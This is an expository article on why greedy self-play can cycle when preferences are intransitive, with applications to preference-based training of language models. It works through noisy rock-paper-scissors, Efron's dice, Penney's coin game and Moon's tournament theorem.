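# Why training a policy to beat its latest version can cycle when preferences are intransitive

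## Preference games and training against the latest policy

Many learning systems are trained on comparisons rather than scores. A person reads two answers from a language model and picks the better one, or two game-playing programs play a match and one wins. A developer who has only such comparisons still needs a training target. One simple option is to train the system to beat its current version as often as possible, replace the old version with the new one, and repeat. Chess and Go programs have become very strong through forms of this method, called self-play.

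The procedure relies on the assumption that a version that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones, which Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) state explicitly in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. This holds if "beats" is transitive, meaning that whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive. Paper beats rock and scissors beat paper, but scissors lose to rock, so a player who always switches to whatever beats the last move cycles through the three moves. Whether a training procedure also cycles depends on how it selects the opponent and how much it changes the policy at each step.

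### Options, policies and win rates

An option is anything a judge can compare with another of its kind, such as a move in a game, a response to a prompt, or a fixed strategy. The preference probability P(y ≻ z) is the chance that option y wins a comparison with option z. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest reading it as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to z. If 70 people in 100 prefer y, then P(y ≻ z) = 0.7 and P(z ≻ y) = 0.3, since the two must sum to 1. An option's preference probability against itself is 1/2. The margin is the preference probability minus 1/2, so y has a margin of 0.2 over z and z has a margin of −0.2 over y. One option beats another when its margin is positive.

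A policy is a probability distribution over options. It is pure if it always picks the same option and mixed otherwise. A language model that samples its responses is normally a mixed policy. The win rate of one policy against another is the average preference probability when each samples an option. A policy that plays y and z half the time each has a win rate of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6 against a policy that always plays z. With many prompts, the win rate is also averaged over prompts, but one prompt is enough for the argument here.

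A best response to an opponent is an option or policy with the highest win rate against it. If only y and z are available and the opponent always plays z, the best response is y, with a win rate of 0.7. The mixture described above has a win rate of only 0.6. A mixed policy's win rate is an average of its options' win rates, so it can't exceed the best of them. With finitely many options, every opponent therefore has at least one pure best response, which we can find by checking each option.

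A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.55, while B beats C with probability 0.9. A is the Condorcet winner. But A wins (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.55)/3 = 0.55 of the time against an opponent that picks among the three at random, while B wins (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.6. B is the best response to that opponent, even though it loses to A. So the choice of opponent can change the result of training even when the preferences contain no cycle.

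### How consistent people produce a cycle

A Condorcet winner may not exist even when every rater has a consistent ranking. Suppose three raters rank three responses. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. The first and third prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. If we pick a rater at random, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, so the averaged preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in the eighteenth century, and Munos and colleagues obtain the same cycle from three people who each give every response a numerical score.

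If three raters each pick one of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6 per cent, give a cycle. Cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with at least three raters whose rankings follow a standard random-choice model, the probability of at least one cycle among n responses is at least 1 − e^(−poly(n)), where poly(n) is a positive polynomial in n. The bound depends on the model of the raters, and it covers a cycle anywhere in the set. A cycle among three poor responses doesn't affect a fourth that beats them all.

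An individual's preferences may be intransitive too. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported such choices in 1969, although Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long studied whether people really have intransitive preferences.

Policies can form a cycle even when the options are strictly ordered. Munos and colleagues give an example with the numbers 1 to 9, where the higher number wins. One policy draws at random from {2, 4, 9}, another from {1, 6, 8} and another from {3, 5, 7}. The first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. A learner free to choose any number would pick 9 and stay there, but one confined to these three policies cannot settle on an unbeaten policy because each loses to another.

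### The preference game and its equilibrium

Rock-paper-scissors with some noise gives a cleaner cycle. Paper beats Rock, Scissors beats Paper, and Rock beats Scissors, each with probability 0.9, a margin of 0.4 over even odds. Each entry below is the probability that the row option beats the column option.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Paper | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
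| Scissors | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Any such table defines a preference game. Two players each choose a policy, each policy proposes an option, and each player's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers their option. The payoffs sum to 1 and both players have the same options, so the game is constant-sum and symmetric.

An equilibrium policy is one that no opponent beats more than half the time. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) named it the von Neumann winner, and *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) notes that social choice theorists had already studied it as the maximal lottery. Unlike a Condorcet winner, it always exists. Let v be the highest win rate that a player can guarantee against any opponent. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v is also the lowest win rate to which the opponent can hold the player. Because the game is symmetric,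 the highest win rate the opponent can guarantee is also v, which holds the player to 1 − v. Hence v = 1 − v, so v = 1/2, and some policy has a win rate of at least 1/2 against every opponent.

In the noisy rock-paper-scissors game, this policy plays each option one third of the time. Any option has a win rate of (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3 = 0.5 against it, and so does any mixture of options. Against any other policy, some option wins more than half the time. If a policy plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities r, p and s, then Rock's win rate against it is 0.5 + 0.4(s − p), Paper's is 0.5 + 0.4(r − s) and Scissors' is 0.5 + 0.4(p − r). If none of these win rates exceeds 0.5, then s ≤ p, r ≤ s and p ≤ r, so r, p and s must be equal.

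The exploitability of a policy is the highest win rate any opponent achieves against it, minus 1/2. Always playing Rock has an exploitability of 0.4, because Paper beats it 90 per cent of the time. A policy that plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an exploitability of 0.12, because its strongest opponent, Paper, wins 62 per cent of the time. Playing all three with equal probability has an exploitability of zero.

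Zero exploitability is a modest guarantee, since the equal mixture does not lose to any opponent on average but in this game does not beat any either, even one that always plays Rock. The guarantee is more useful when a Condorcet winner exists because, as Dudík and colleagues point out, that winner is then the only equilibrium policy. They also note that duplicating an option does not disturb the equilibrium but can change which option has the best average record. If a second copy of Scissors is added to this game, Rock's win rate against a uniformly random option rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but the equilibrium still gives the two copies a combined probability of one third, which can be split between them in any way.

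### Greedy self-play

The training procedure described at the outset can now be put exactly. Greedy self-play starts from some policy π₀ and repeats the following steps for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

1. Hold the current policy πₜ fixed as the opponent.
2. Compute the win rate P(y ≻ πₜ) of every option y against it.
3. Let πₜ₊₁ be the pure policy that always plays the option with the highest win rate, with a rule chosen in advance to break ties.
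4. Make πₜ₊₁ the new opponent and discard πₜ.

Balduzzi and colleagues' self-play algorithm is looser. Each round only has to produce a new agent that beats the latest one by a set margin, if such an agent can be found. Greedy self-play is the extreme case, in which each round finds a best response to the latest agent and ignores earlier versions.

Here are four rounds of noisy rock-paper-scissors, starting from a policy that always plays Rock.

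| Round | Opponent | Rock's win rate | Paper's win rate | Scissors' win rate | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Paper |
| 2 | Paper | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Scissors |
| 3 | Scissors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Rock |
| 4 | Rock | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Paper |

Every new policy beats its predecessor 90 per cent of the time, yet the procedure returns to Rock after three rounds. Since each policy depends only on the one before it, the same three rounds then repeat indefinitely. Exploitability stays at 0.4 throughout. Starting from a mixed policy makes little difference. With probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first round produces Paper, and the same cycle follows. The procedure moves away even from the equilibrium policy, the equal mixture, which is the only policy in the game that cannot be exploited. All three options tie at 0.5 against it, so the tie-breaking rule picks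 one of them as the next policy.

Training against a fixed opponent can look like training against the latest policy over a single round, but it does not cycle. If the opponent is always Rock, the best response is Paper in every round, so training settles on Paper. Paper still loses to Scissors nine times in ten, so the resulting policy is as exploitable as the ones in the cycle.

If the preferences come from an underlying scale of strength, the distinction matters much less. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive when each agent has a rating and the margin between two agents is the difference of their ratings. The agent with the highest rating is then the best response to everyone, and training against any opponent leads the learner to it. They prefer self-play in closely related games for a practical reason. When the learner already beats a weak fixed opponent nearly every time,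 further improvement hardly changes the win rate, so there is almost no training signal. An opponent that improves along with the learner keeps the matches close.

### Why the opponent matters in preference training

The usual method for language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback, does not appear to involve an opponent. Developers fit a reward model, which gives each response a single score, to a set of human comparisons, and then train the policy to produce responses with high scores. Because each response has a single score, the preferences the reward model represents must be transitive. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if a beats c, c beats d and d beats a, a reward r that reproduced this cycle would need r(a) > r(c), r(c) > r(d) and r(d) > r(a), which is impossible.

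Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses and three types of people. The first type prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, the third prefers 3 to 2, and each is indifferent about the other pairs. If the types make up 30.3, 34.8 and 34.8 per cent of the population, response 1 gets a slightly higher score than the others. A policy that maximises the score then always produces response 1, even though the population prefers response 2 to it with a probability of about 0.65. If the first type becomes slightly more common than the other two, the trained policy switches abruptly to response 2. The equilibrium policy changes smoothly instead, and for the shares given here it plays responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of about 0.348, 0.348 and 0.303.

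A reward model's scores still depend on an opponent, the policy that supplied the compared responses. Munos and colleagues prove that when those responses all come from one policy, the best-fitting scores of the usual kind reproduce each response's win rate against that policy. Among those responses, the one with the highest win rate therefore gets the highest score. Developers who collect fresh comparisons from the latest model, refit the scores and then maximise them without restraint are taking a step very close to greedy self-play.

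Other methods drop the single score and directly maximise the win rate under a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates which one a person would choose. According to *RSPO* (2025), most such self-play methods aim for the equilibrium policy, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same two-player game to diffusion models. A preference model can represent a cycle, so the danger that single scores ruled out returns. The best response now depends on the opponent, and the designer has to choose that opponent. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) train each round's policy against the previous round's, as greedy self-play does, but they raise the probability of winning responses by a limited factor instead of jumping to the best one. Munos and colleagues use a blend of the current and initial policies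 as the opponent. Swamy and colleagues let a single policy compete with itself. Their guarantee of reaching an approximate equilibrium applies to the average of all the policies produced during training, so the latest policy may keep changing.

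## Why greedy self-play can repeat forever, with two worked examples

In noisy rock-paper-scissors, greedy self-play goes from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock. It must also loop in any preference game with finitely many options where every option loses to some other. The proof uses the best-response graph, which has one arrow from each option to its best response. If several options share the highest win rate, the tie-breaking rule chooses between them. Once greedy self-play reaches a pure policy, it follows the arrows.

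Game theorists draw the same kind of diagram for two players who take turns. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) uses arrows to show each player's best reply to the other's last move, and *InnateCoder* (2025) calls the turn-taking procedure iterated best response. In a preference game, both players have the same options and face the same judge, so taking turns produces the same sequence as a single policy that keeps replacing itself.

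### A pure option is always among the best responses

Let μ be a policy that picks option y with probability μ(y), and let π be its opponent. The win rate of μ is the average of its options' win rates:

P(μ ≻ π) = Σ μ(y) P(y ≻ π), summed over all options y.

This expression is linear in μ, so no mixture of options has a higher win rate against a fixed opponent than the best single option. Let m be the highest win rate of any single option against π. Each term of the sum is at most μ(y) × m, and the probabilities μ(y) add up to 1, so the total is at most m. Always playing the option with win rate m achieves this bound.

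The sum equals m only if μ puts all its probability on options whose win rate is m. A mixed policy is therefore a best response only if every option it uses is also a best response.

### Finitely many options force a loop

Suppose there are n options. From the first round onwards, every policy is pure, meaning it always plays one of those n options, so at least two of any n + 1 successive policies must be the same. Suppose rounds i and j produce the same policy, with i before j. The next policy depends only on the current one, and the tie-breaking rule always resolves the same tie in the same way. Rounds i + 1 and j + 1 therefore also produce the same policy, as do rounds i + 2 and j + 2, and so on forever.

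The tail is the number of rounds before the sequence enters the loop, and the cycle length is the number of distinct policies in the loop. If the starting policy is pure, the tail and the cycle length add up to at most n. A mixed starting policy can add one round to the tail, since greedy self-play never returns to it. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, begin from the same observation for two players. When the players take turns best-responding, they eventually repeat one sequence of actions.

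This argument holds whether or not the new policy is good, because any fixed rule that turns one pure policy into another must eventually loop. The loop may have length one, in which case training has settled. The requirement that each new policy be a best response limits which loops are possible.

### Only an unbeaten option can be a resting point

An option has a win rate of 1/2 against itself, so it is a best response to itself exactly when no other option beats it with a win rate above 1/2. Greedy self-play moves on whenever some option beats the current one, so it never settles if every option loses to another.

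*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves a more general version. If the sequence of best responses stops changing, the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning each is a best response to the other. This doesn't guarantee that the sequence will stop. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (2021) notes that when players move in random order, even a game with a pure equilibrium may contain a group of other outcomes that players cannot leave once they enter it.

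Tie-breaking can cause a cycle even when one option is unbeaten. Suppose A beats C, C beats B, and A and B tie. Nothing beats A, so A and B are both best responses to A. If the tie-breaking rule favours B, the sequence goes from A to B, then to C, then back to A. If the rule instead keeps the current option whenever it is among the best responses, the sequence stays at an unbeaten option once it reaches one.

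### Two options cannot form a loop

If y beats x, then x can't be the best response to y, because x's win rate against y is below 1/2, while y's win rate against itself is exactly 1/2. A learner that moves from x to y because y wins therefore never moves straight back.

A loop of two options can occur only through ties. Suppose y is a best response to x, and x is a best response to y. Then y does at least as well against x as x does against itself, so P(y ≻ x) is at least 1/2. By the same reasoning, P(x ≻ y) is at least 1/2. The two probabilities sum to 1, so both equal 1/2, and x is among the best responses to itself. A tie-breaking rule that keeps the current option then stays at x, while one that always switches could alternate between x and y, although neither option loses to anything. Without such ties, the shortest loop in which the policy changes has three members, as in rock-paper-scissors.

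The proof depends on both sides wanting the same thing. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. If the players take turns best-responding, they cycle forever, even though each has only two options. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* calls this a 2-cycle because each player moves twice before it repeats.

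### Why greedy self-play misses a mixed equilibrium

When every option loses to another, no pure policy is an equilibrium. The minimax theorem still guarantees an equilibrium, so it must be mixed. Greedy self-play cannot reach such an equilibrium because it produces only pure policies.

Greedy self-play also leaves a mixed equilibrium if it starts there. No option has a win rate above 1/2 against the equilibrium policy π\*. The win rate of π\* against itself is exactly 1/2, and it is the average of the win rates of the options π\* uses. Since none of those can be above 1/2, each must equal 1/2. Every option π\* uses is therefore a best response to it. Greedy self-play picks one of these options and plays it every time, and some other option beats that option.

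Letting the learner keep a mixed policy that is already a best response would stop it from leaving the equilibrium, but wouldn't help a learner that started elsewhere. Any policy that is not an equilibrium loses to some pure option, so the learner would still switch to one in the next round.

Each round's win rate against the previous version equals 1/2 plus that version's exploitability. A high win rate therefore shows only that the previous version was exploitable.

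### What the proofs assume

The loop argument rests on five premises, and changing any of them can change the outcome.

1. There are finitely many options. With infinitely many, the sequence may never return to an earlier policy. Suppose the options are the points on a circle and each point loses most heavily to the point one radian ahead. Greedy self-play then moves one radian per round and never lands on the same point twice, because a full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational. Infinitely many options can still produce a loop, however. In the disc game of Balduzzi and colleagues, the agents are the points of a disc, and the best response to any point except the centre lies on the rim a quarter turn away, so the sequence enters a loop of four.

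2. Each round finds an exact best response. An approximate method may find a different winning option, and random errors can carry it from one loop to another. If every option loses to another and each round still finds some winner, the policy keeps changing.

3. The tie-breaking rule is fixed. If the learner breaks ties at random, the same policy can have different successors, so the order need not repeat. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* avoids the problem by considering only games where each best response is unique.

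4. The learner has no memory. An alternative called fictitious play responds to a mixture of all the earlier best responses. *InnateCoder* notes that this finds optimal policies even in rock-paper-scissors. When an old option comes back, the mixture of past opponents has changed, so the next response can be different.

5. The new policy fully replaces the old one. A learner that moves only part of the way towards the best response remains mixed, and there are infinitely many mixtures. *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2012) describes a version with continuous small steps. For some payoffs in rock-paper-scissors the policy circles inwards and reaches the equilibrium, while for others it approaches a permanent triangular path.

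The preferences must also stay the same. If developers retrain the judge between rounds, its preferences may change, and a policy that reappears may have a different best response.

### Efron's dice

Bradley Efron, a statistician, invented a set of four dice that produces a loop of four. Martin Gardner introduced them to the public in 1970, according to Conrey, Gabbard and colleagues (2013), in *Intransitive Dice*. Each player picks a die, both roll, and the higher number wins. The faces are:

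- A: four 4s and two 0s
- B: six 3s
- C: two 6s and four 2s
- D: three 5s and three 1s

Each die is an option, and the probability that it is preferred to another die is its chance of rolling the higher number. No two dice share a number, so each of a pair's 36 combinations of faces has a winner. Counting the wins gives the preference probabilities for all six pairs.

| Pairing | Winning combinations out of 36 | Probability |
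|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4 fours beat 6 threes: 24 | 2/3 |
| B over C | 6 threes beat 4 twos: 24 | 2/3 |
| C over D | 2 sixes beat all 6 faces, 4 twos beat 3 ones: 12 + 12 = 24 | 2/3 |
| D over A | 3 fives beat all 6 faces, 3 ones beat 2 zeros: 18 + 6 = 24 | 2/3 |
| C over A | 2 sixes beat all 6 faces, 4 twos beat 2 zeros: 12 + 8 = 20 | 5/9 |
| B over D | 6 threes beat 3 ones: 18 | 1/2 |

MathWorks' *Brad Efron's Nontransitive Dice* counts the combinations by computer and gets the same odds for all six pairings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Math Chat* reports that a class of eighth-graders in California built dice C and D with every number one higher, which doesn't change which die wins, and rolled them against each other 400 times. C won 66.5 per cent of the rolls.

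The next table shows these results as a preference game. Each entry is the row die's chance, out of 36, of beating the column die. A die against its own copy gets 18, or one half. The last row gives the best response to each column die.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| B | 12 | 18 | 24 | 18 |
| C | 20 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| D | 24 | 18 | 12 | 18 |
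| Best response | D | A | B | C |

No column has a tie for first place, so the tie-breaking rule is never used. Starting from A, greedy self-play moves to D, C, B, and back to A, a cycle of length four. The tail has length zero from any starting die because all four dice are in the cycle. Every new policy beats the previous one two thirds of the time, and every policy has an exploitability of 1/6.

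The dice also contain a shorter cycle of preferences, since A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Greedy self-play never follows this cycle because C wins 20 times in 36 against A, but D wins 24, so the algorithm moves from A to D. If we remove D, C becomes the best response to A, and greedy self-play cycles through the other three dice. A cycle of preferences becomes a loop in training only if each member is the best available response to the one before. The looser self-play algorithm of Balduzzi and colleagues could follow either route if its required margin were below 1/18, which is C's margin over A.

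A policy that plays B and D half the time each is an equilibrium, because every die wins exactly half the time against it. Die A, for example, beats B 24 times in 36 and D 12 times, which averages to 18. A policy that plays A, B and C with probabilities 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7 is also an equilibrium, as is any mixture of the two policies, but greedy self-play reaches none of them.

Each of Efron's four dice beats the next with probability 2/3, which Conrey and colleagues note is the highest possible for a cycle of four independent random numbers. That limit comes from the dice being rolled independently. It doesn't apply when a judge compares two options directly, so noisy rock-paper-scissors can have a cycle with probabilities of 0.9.

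Weaker cycles among dice are common. Conrey and colleagues list the 32 six-sided dice with faces from 1 to 6 and a total of 21. These dice form 4,960 sets of three, of which 2,333 contain no ties. Just under a quarter of those, 577, are intransitive, and in each of them greedy self-play enters a loop of three. Cycles were much rarer when the researchers let the totals vary. In one run with 50-sided dice, only 3 of 1,000 random triples were intransitive, presumably because dice with higher totals beat dice with lower ones, much as stronger players beat weaker ones.

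### Penney's coin game

In Walter Penney's game, each player chooses a sequence of three heads or tails, such as HTH. They then toss a fair coin repeatedly, and the player whose sequence appears first wins. Miller (2019), in *Penney's Game Odds From No-Arbitrage*, explains that the player who chooses second always has an advantage, because for every triple there is another that is more likely to appear first. Greedy self-play therefore can't settle on one triple.

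*The Number of Optimal Strategies in the Penney-Ante Game* (Phillips and Hildebrand, 2021) gives the winning probability for every pair of triples. The table below rearranges these probabilities so that the four triples in the loop come first, and adds 1/2 for a triple against itself. Each entry is the probability that the row triple appears before the column triple.

| | THH | TTH | HTT | HHT | HHH | HTH | THT | TTT |
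|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THH | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| TTH | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 7/10 | 5/8 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| HTT | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 7/8 |
| HHT | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/8 | 7/10 |
| HHH | 1/8 | 3/10 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 5/12 | 1/2 |
| HTH | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 7/12 |
| THT | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 7/12 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
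| TTT | 2/5 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/10 | 1/2 | 5/12 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| Best response | TTH | HTT | HHT | THH | THH | HHT | TTH | HTT |

The easiest entry to check is THH against HHH. HHH wins only if the first three tosses are all heads, which happens one time in eight. Otherwise, a tail comes immediately before the first run of three heads, and that tail and the next two heads complete a THH before HHH appears. So THH wins with probability 7/8.

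For other pairs, such as TTH against THH, Miller uses a betting argument. Suppose Bob starts a new one-dollar bet on TTH before every toss, and Ann does the same with THH. Each bet covers the next three tosses. It doubles in value with every correct toss and becomes worthless at the first wrong one. Bob and Ann bet against each other, so their stakes cancel. They stop when either triple appears and pay out every live bet at its current value.

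If TTH appears first, Bob's completed bet is worth $8. Ann has a live bet worth $4, because the last two tosses, T and H, are the first two letters of her triple. Bob gains $4 overall. If THH appears first, Ann's completed bet is worth $8 and Bob has no live bets, because TTH starts with neither HH nor H. Bob loses $8. All the bets are fair, so his expected profit is zero. If p is the probability that TTH appears first, then 4p = 8(1 − p), which gives p = 2/3, as in the table.

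The calculation also suggests how to choose a good response. TTH ends with the two letters that THH starts with, so it often appears just before THH can finish. Phillips and Hildebrand report that Guibas and Odlyzko proved that the best response to any string of three or more letters is one new letter followed by all but the last letter of the opponent's string. For triples, the table shows that the new letter is always the opposite of the opponent's middle letter. Csirik later proved that the two candidates for the new letter never do equally well, so each triple has a single best response and the graph has exactly eight arrows under any tie-breaking rule.

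```
HHH --> THH --> TTH <-- THT
         ^       |
         |       v
HTH --> HHT <-- HTT <-- TTT
```

The loop runs from THH to TTH to HTT to HHT and back to THH. *The Penney's Game with Group Action* (2020) gives the same four steps as its example of a non-transitive game. The other four triples, HHH, HTH, THT and TTT, each lead into the loop after one round. No arrow points to them, so greedy self-play never returns to one after leaving it. The tail is therefore one from these triples and zero from those in the loop, and the cycle length is always four.

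Exploitability rises and falls around the loop. THH and HTT each lose to their best response with probability 2/3, so their exploitability is 1/6. TTH and HHT each lose to theirs with probability 3/4, so their exploitability is 1/4. Half of the steps in the loop therefore replace a policy with a more exploitable one, even though each new policy beats its predecessor at least two thirds of the time. A learner that starts at THT, which has an exploitability of 1/6, becomes more exploitable in its first round and never returns to THT.

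This game also has an equilibrium policy, which is to choose THH or HTT with equal probability. By the table, HTH, HTT, THH and THT each win half the time against this mixture, HHT and TTH win about 46 per cent, and HHH and TTT win about 26 per cent, so no triple wins more than half the time. The equilibrium uses only two of the four triples in the loop. Playing all four equally often is not an equilibrium, since THH and HTT each win about 52 per cent of the time against that mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, playing the loop's members equally often is the equilibrium, but that depends on the game's symmetry.

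With sequences of two tosses instead of three, whether the learner cycles depends on how it breaks ties. TH beats HH with probability 3/4, HT beats TT with the same probability, and all other pairs are even, so nothing beats TH or HT. A learner that starts at HH moves to TH and stays there if it keeps its current sequence in a tie. It cycles if it instead breaks ties by preferring HH, then TT, then the other two. From TH it moves to TT, which ties with TH. From TT it moves to HT, the only sequence that beats TT. From HT it moves to HH, which ties with HT, and from HH it returns to TH. In each cycle, the learner reaches both unbeaten sequences and replaces each with one that loses to its best response with probability 3/4.

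## What determines the length of a cycle

Noisy rock-paper-scissors has a cycle of length three, while Efron's dice and Penney's game each have one of length four. Without ties, a loop in which the policy changes can have any length from three up to the number of options. Which loop the learner enters can depend on the starting policy, and the sizes of the margins matter as well as which options beat which.

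### Rings of options

Suppose at least three options form a ring in which each beats the one before it with probability 0.9, and all other pairs are evenly matched. The best response to any option is then the next one round the ring, so greedy self-play visits all n options before it returns to its start. With n = 3, this is noisy rock-paper-scissors. With n = 100, the learner returns to its starting option after 100 rounds, even though it beats its predecessor 90 per cent of the time in every round.

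The same number of options can also hold a shorter loop. Suppose k options form a ring and the other n − k form a line that leads to it. Each option in the line loses to the next with probability 0.9, the last one loses to a member of the ring with probability 0.9, and all remaining pairs tie. A learner that starts at the far end of the line goes through a tail of n − k rounds and then enters a loop of length k. With ten options and a ring of three, it plays seven options once each before the loop starts. Its exploitability stays at 0.4 throughout, so it does not improve by that measure during the seven rounds in the line.

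When preferences contain two separate rings, the cycle length can depend on the starting policy. Suppose seven options form a small ring of three and a large ring of four, and options from different rings tie. A learner that starts in the small ring cycles through three options, and one that starts in the large ring cycles through four. A mixed starting policy can lead to either ring. If it plays one option of the small ring with probability 0.51 and one option of the large ring with probability 0.49, the best response is in the small ring, with a win rate of 70.4 per cent, compared with 69.6 per cent for the best option in the large ring. If the two probabilities are swapped, the learner enters the large ring instead.

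The learner may also get stuck in the worse ring. If every option in the large ring beats every option in the small ring 80 per cent of the time, a learner in the small ring still stays there, because the next option in that ring beats the current one 90 per cent of the time. The learner cycles forever among the three options of the small ring. Playing the four options of the large ring equally often is an equilibrium policy, and it would beat anything this learner produces 80 per cent of the time.

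### Why margins matter

In a ring, each option loses to only one other, so the wins alone determine the loop. Usually an option loses to several others, and the next option is the one that beats it by the largest margin.

In a five-option version of rock-paper-scissors, the options A, B, C, D and E are arranged in a circle, and each loses to the next two. For example, A loses to B and C, and E loses to A and B. Suppose each option loses to one of these two with probability 0.9 and to the other with probability 0.6. The best response to an option is the one that beats it with probability 0.9. If that is always the nearer of the two, the learner moves around the circle one step at a time. The table shows what happens when some options lose more heavily to the farther one.

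| Options that lose more heavily to the farther winner | Loop | Length |
|---|---|---|
| None | A → B → C → D → E → A | 5 |
| A | A → C → D → E → A | 4 |
| A and C | A → C → E → A | 3 |
| All five | A → C → E → B → D → A | 5 |

Who beats whom is the same in all four rows. In the last row, the learner takes two steps at a time and goes round the circle twice before it repeats.

Each of the five options loses to two others and can lose more heavily to either, which gives 2⁵ = 32 patterns. A loop of four omits one option. The steps of the other four are then fixed, but the omitted option can point to either of the two that beat it, so there are 5 × 2 = 10 such patterns. A loop of three omits two options that aren't neighbours on the circle. There are five such pairs, and each omitted option can again point to either of the two that beat it, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 patterns. In the remaining two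 patterns, all the steps have the same size and the loop includes all five options. If the margins were independent random numbers from one distribution, the probability of a loop would be 62.5 per cent for length three, 31.25 per cent for length four and 6.25 per cent for length five.

A tiny difference in win rates can determine which policy the learner moves to next. If B beats A 76 per cent of the time and C beats A 75 per cent of the time, the learner moves from A to B. A developer who estimates these rates from a few hundred comparisons could easily rank them in the wrong order. The learner would then move from A to C and might enter a loop of a different length.

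### Moon's theorem

The five-option game is one case of a general result about diagrams in which an arrow runs from each option to every option that beats it. Mathematicians call such a diagram a tournament if no two options tie. A tournament is strongly connected if a path of arrows leads from each option to every other.

John Moon proved in *On subtournaments of a tournament* (1966) that in a strongly connected tournament with n options, each option lies on a cycle of every length from 3 to n. Paul Camion had earlier shown that such a tournament has a cycle through all the options, and Leo Moser had refined his argument to show that it has at least one cycle of each of these lengths.

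One proof starts with a cycle of three and makes it longer. For any option x, strong connection requires a path from the options that beat x back to x, and such a path can reach x only through an option that x beats. So some option w that beats x must lose to some option l that x beats, which gives the three-option cycle x → w → l → x.

Now suppose x lies on a cycle of k options and at least one option is outside it. If an outside option y beats some members of the cycle and loses to others, then somewhere on the cycle a member that loses to y comes just before one that beats y. Inserting y between them gives a cycle of length k + 1. Otherwise, every outside option either beats all the members or loses to all of them. Some option s that beats every member must then lose to some option t that loses to every member, because otherwise no path would lead back to the cycle. Replacing one member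 other than x with s followed by t again gives a cycle of length k + 1. Repeating this step produces every length up to n.

Moon's theorem covers all n(n − 1)/2 arrows in the tournament, but greedy self-play uses only n of them, one from each option, so the theorem doesn't determine which cycle training follows. It does show that in a strongly connected tournament, the training cycle can have any length from 3 to n, whatever the starting option, depending on the margins. If each win along a chosen cycle has probability 0.9 and every other win has probability 0.6, the best response to each member of the cycle is the next member, so the learner follows that cycle.

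A stronger result holds when every option beats the same number of others, as in the five-option game. Alspach, in *Cycles of each length in regular tournaments*, proved that each arrow of such a tournament lies on a cycle of every length from 3 to n. So even if a developer knows that the learner in that game will move from A to B, the loop containing that step could have length three, four or five.

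Removing an option may not stop the cycling either. According to *Moon-type theorems on circuits in strongly connected tournaments* (2023), every strongly connected tournament with at least four options has at least two that can each be removed on their own and leave it strongly connected. If a developer deletes one of these, Moon's theorem still applies to the remaining n − 1 options.

A tournament that isn't strongly connected splits into ranked groups, where every member of a higher group beats every member of a lower one. No arrow leads from a higher group to a lower one, so a loop stays inside a single group, and its length is at most the size of the largest group. The loop doesn't have to be in the highest group, for the same reason that a learner can stay in the worse of two rings.

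### Ties

When two options share the highest win rate, the tie-breaking rule can determine the length of the cycle. Such ties are common in games where every win counts the same.

*Different Forms of Imbalance in Strongly Playable Discrete Games I* (Maimon, 2025) describes a French version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option, the well. The well beats rock and scissors and loses to paper, while the other three keep their usual relations. If the stronger option in each pair wins with probability 0.9, scissors is the only best response to paper, and paper is the only best response to the well. But paper and the well are equally good responses to rock, and rock and the well are equally good responses to scissors, so the tie-breaking rule determines which response is chosen in those two cases.

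| Response to scissors | Response to rock | Loop | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | Either | Scissors → Well → Paper → Scissors | 3 |
| Rock | Paper | Scissors → Rock → Paper → Scissors | 3 |
| Rock | Well | Scissors → Rock → Well → Paper → Scissors | 4 |

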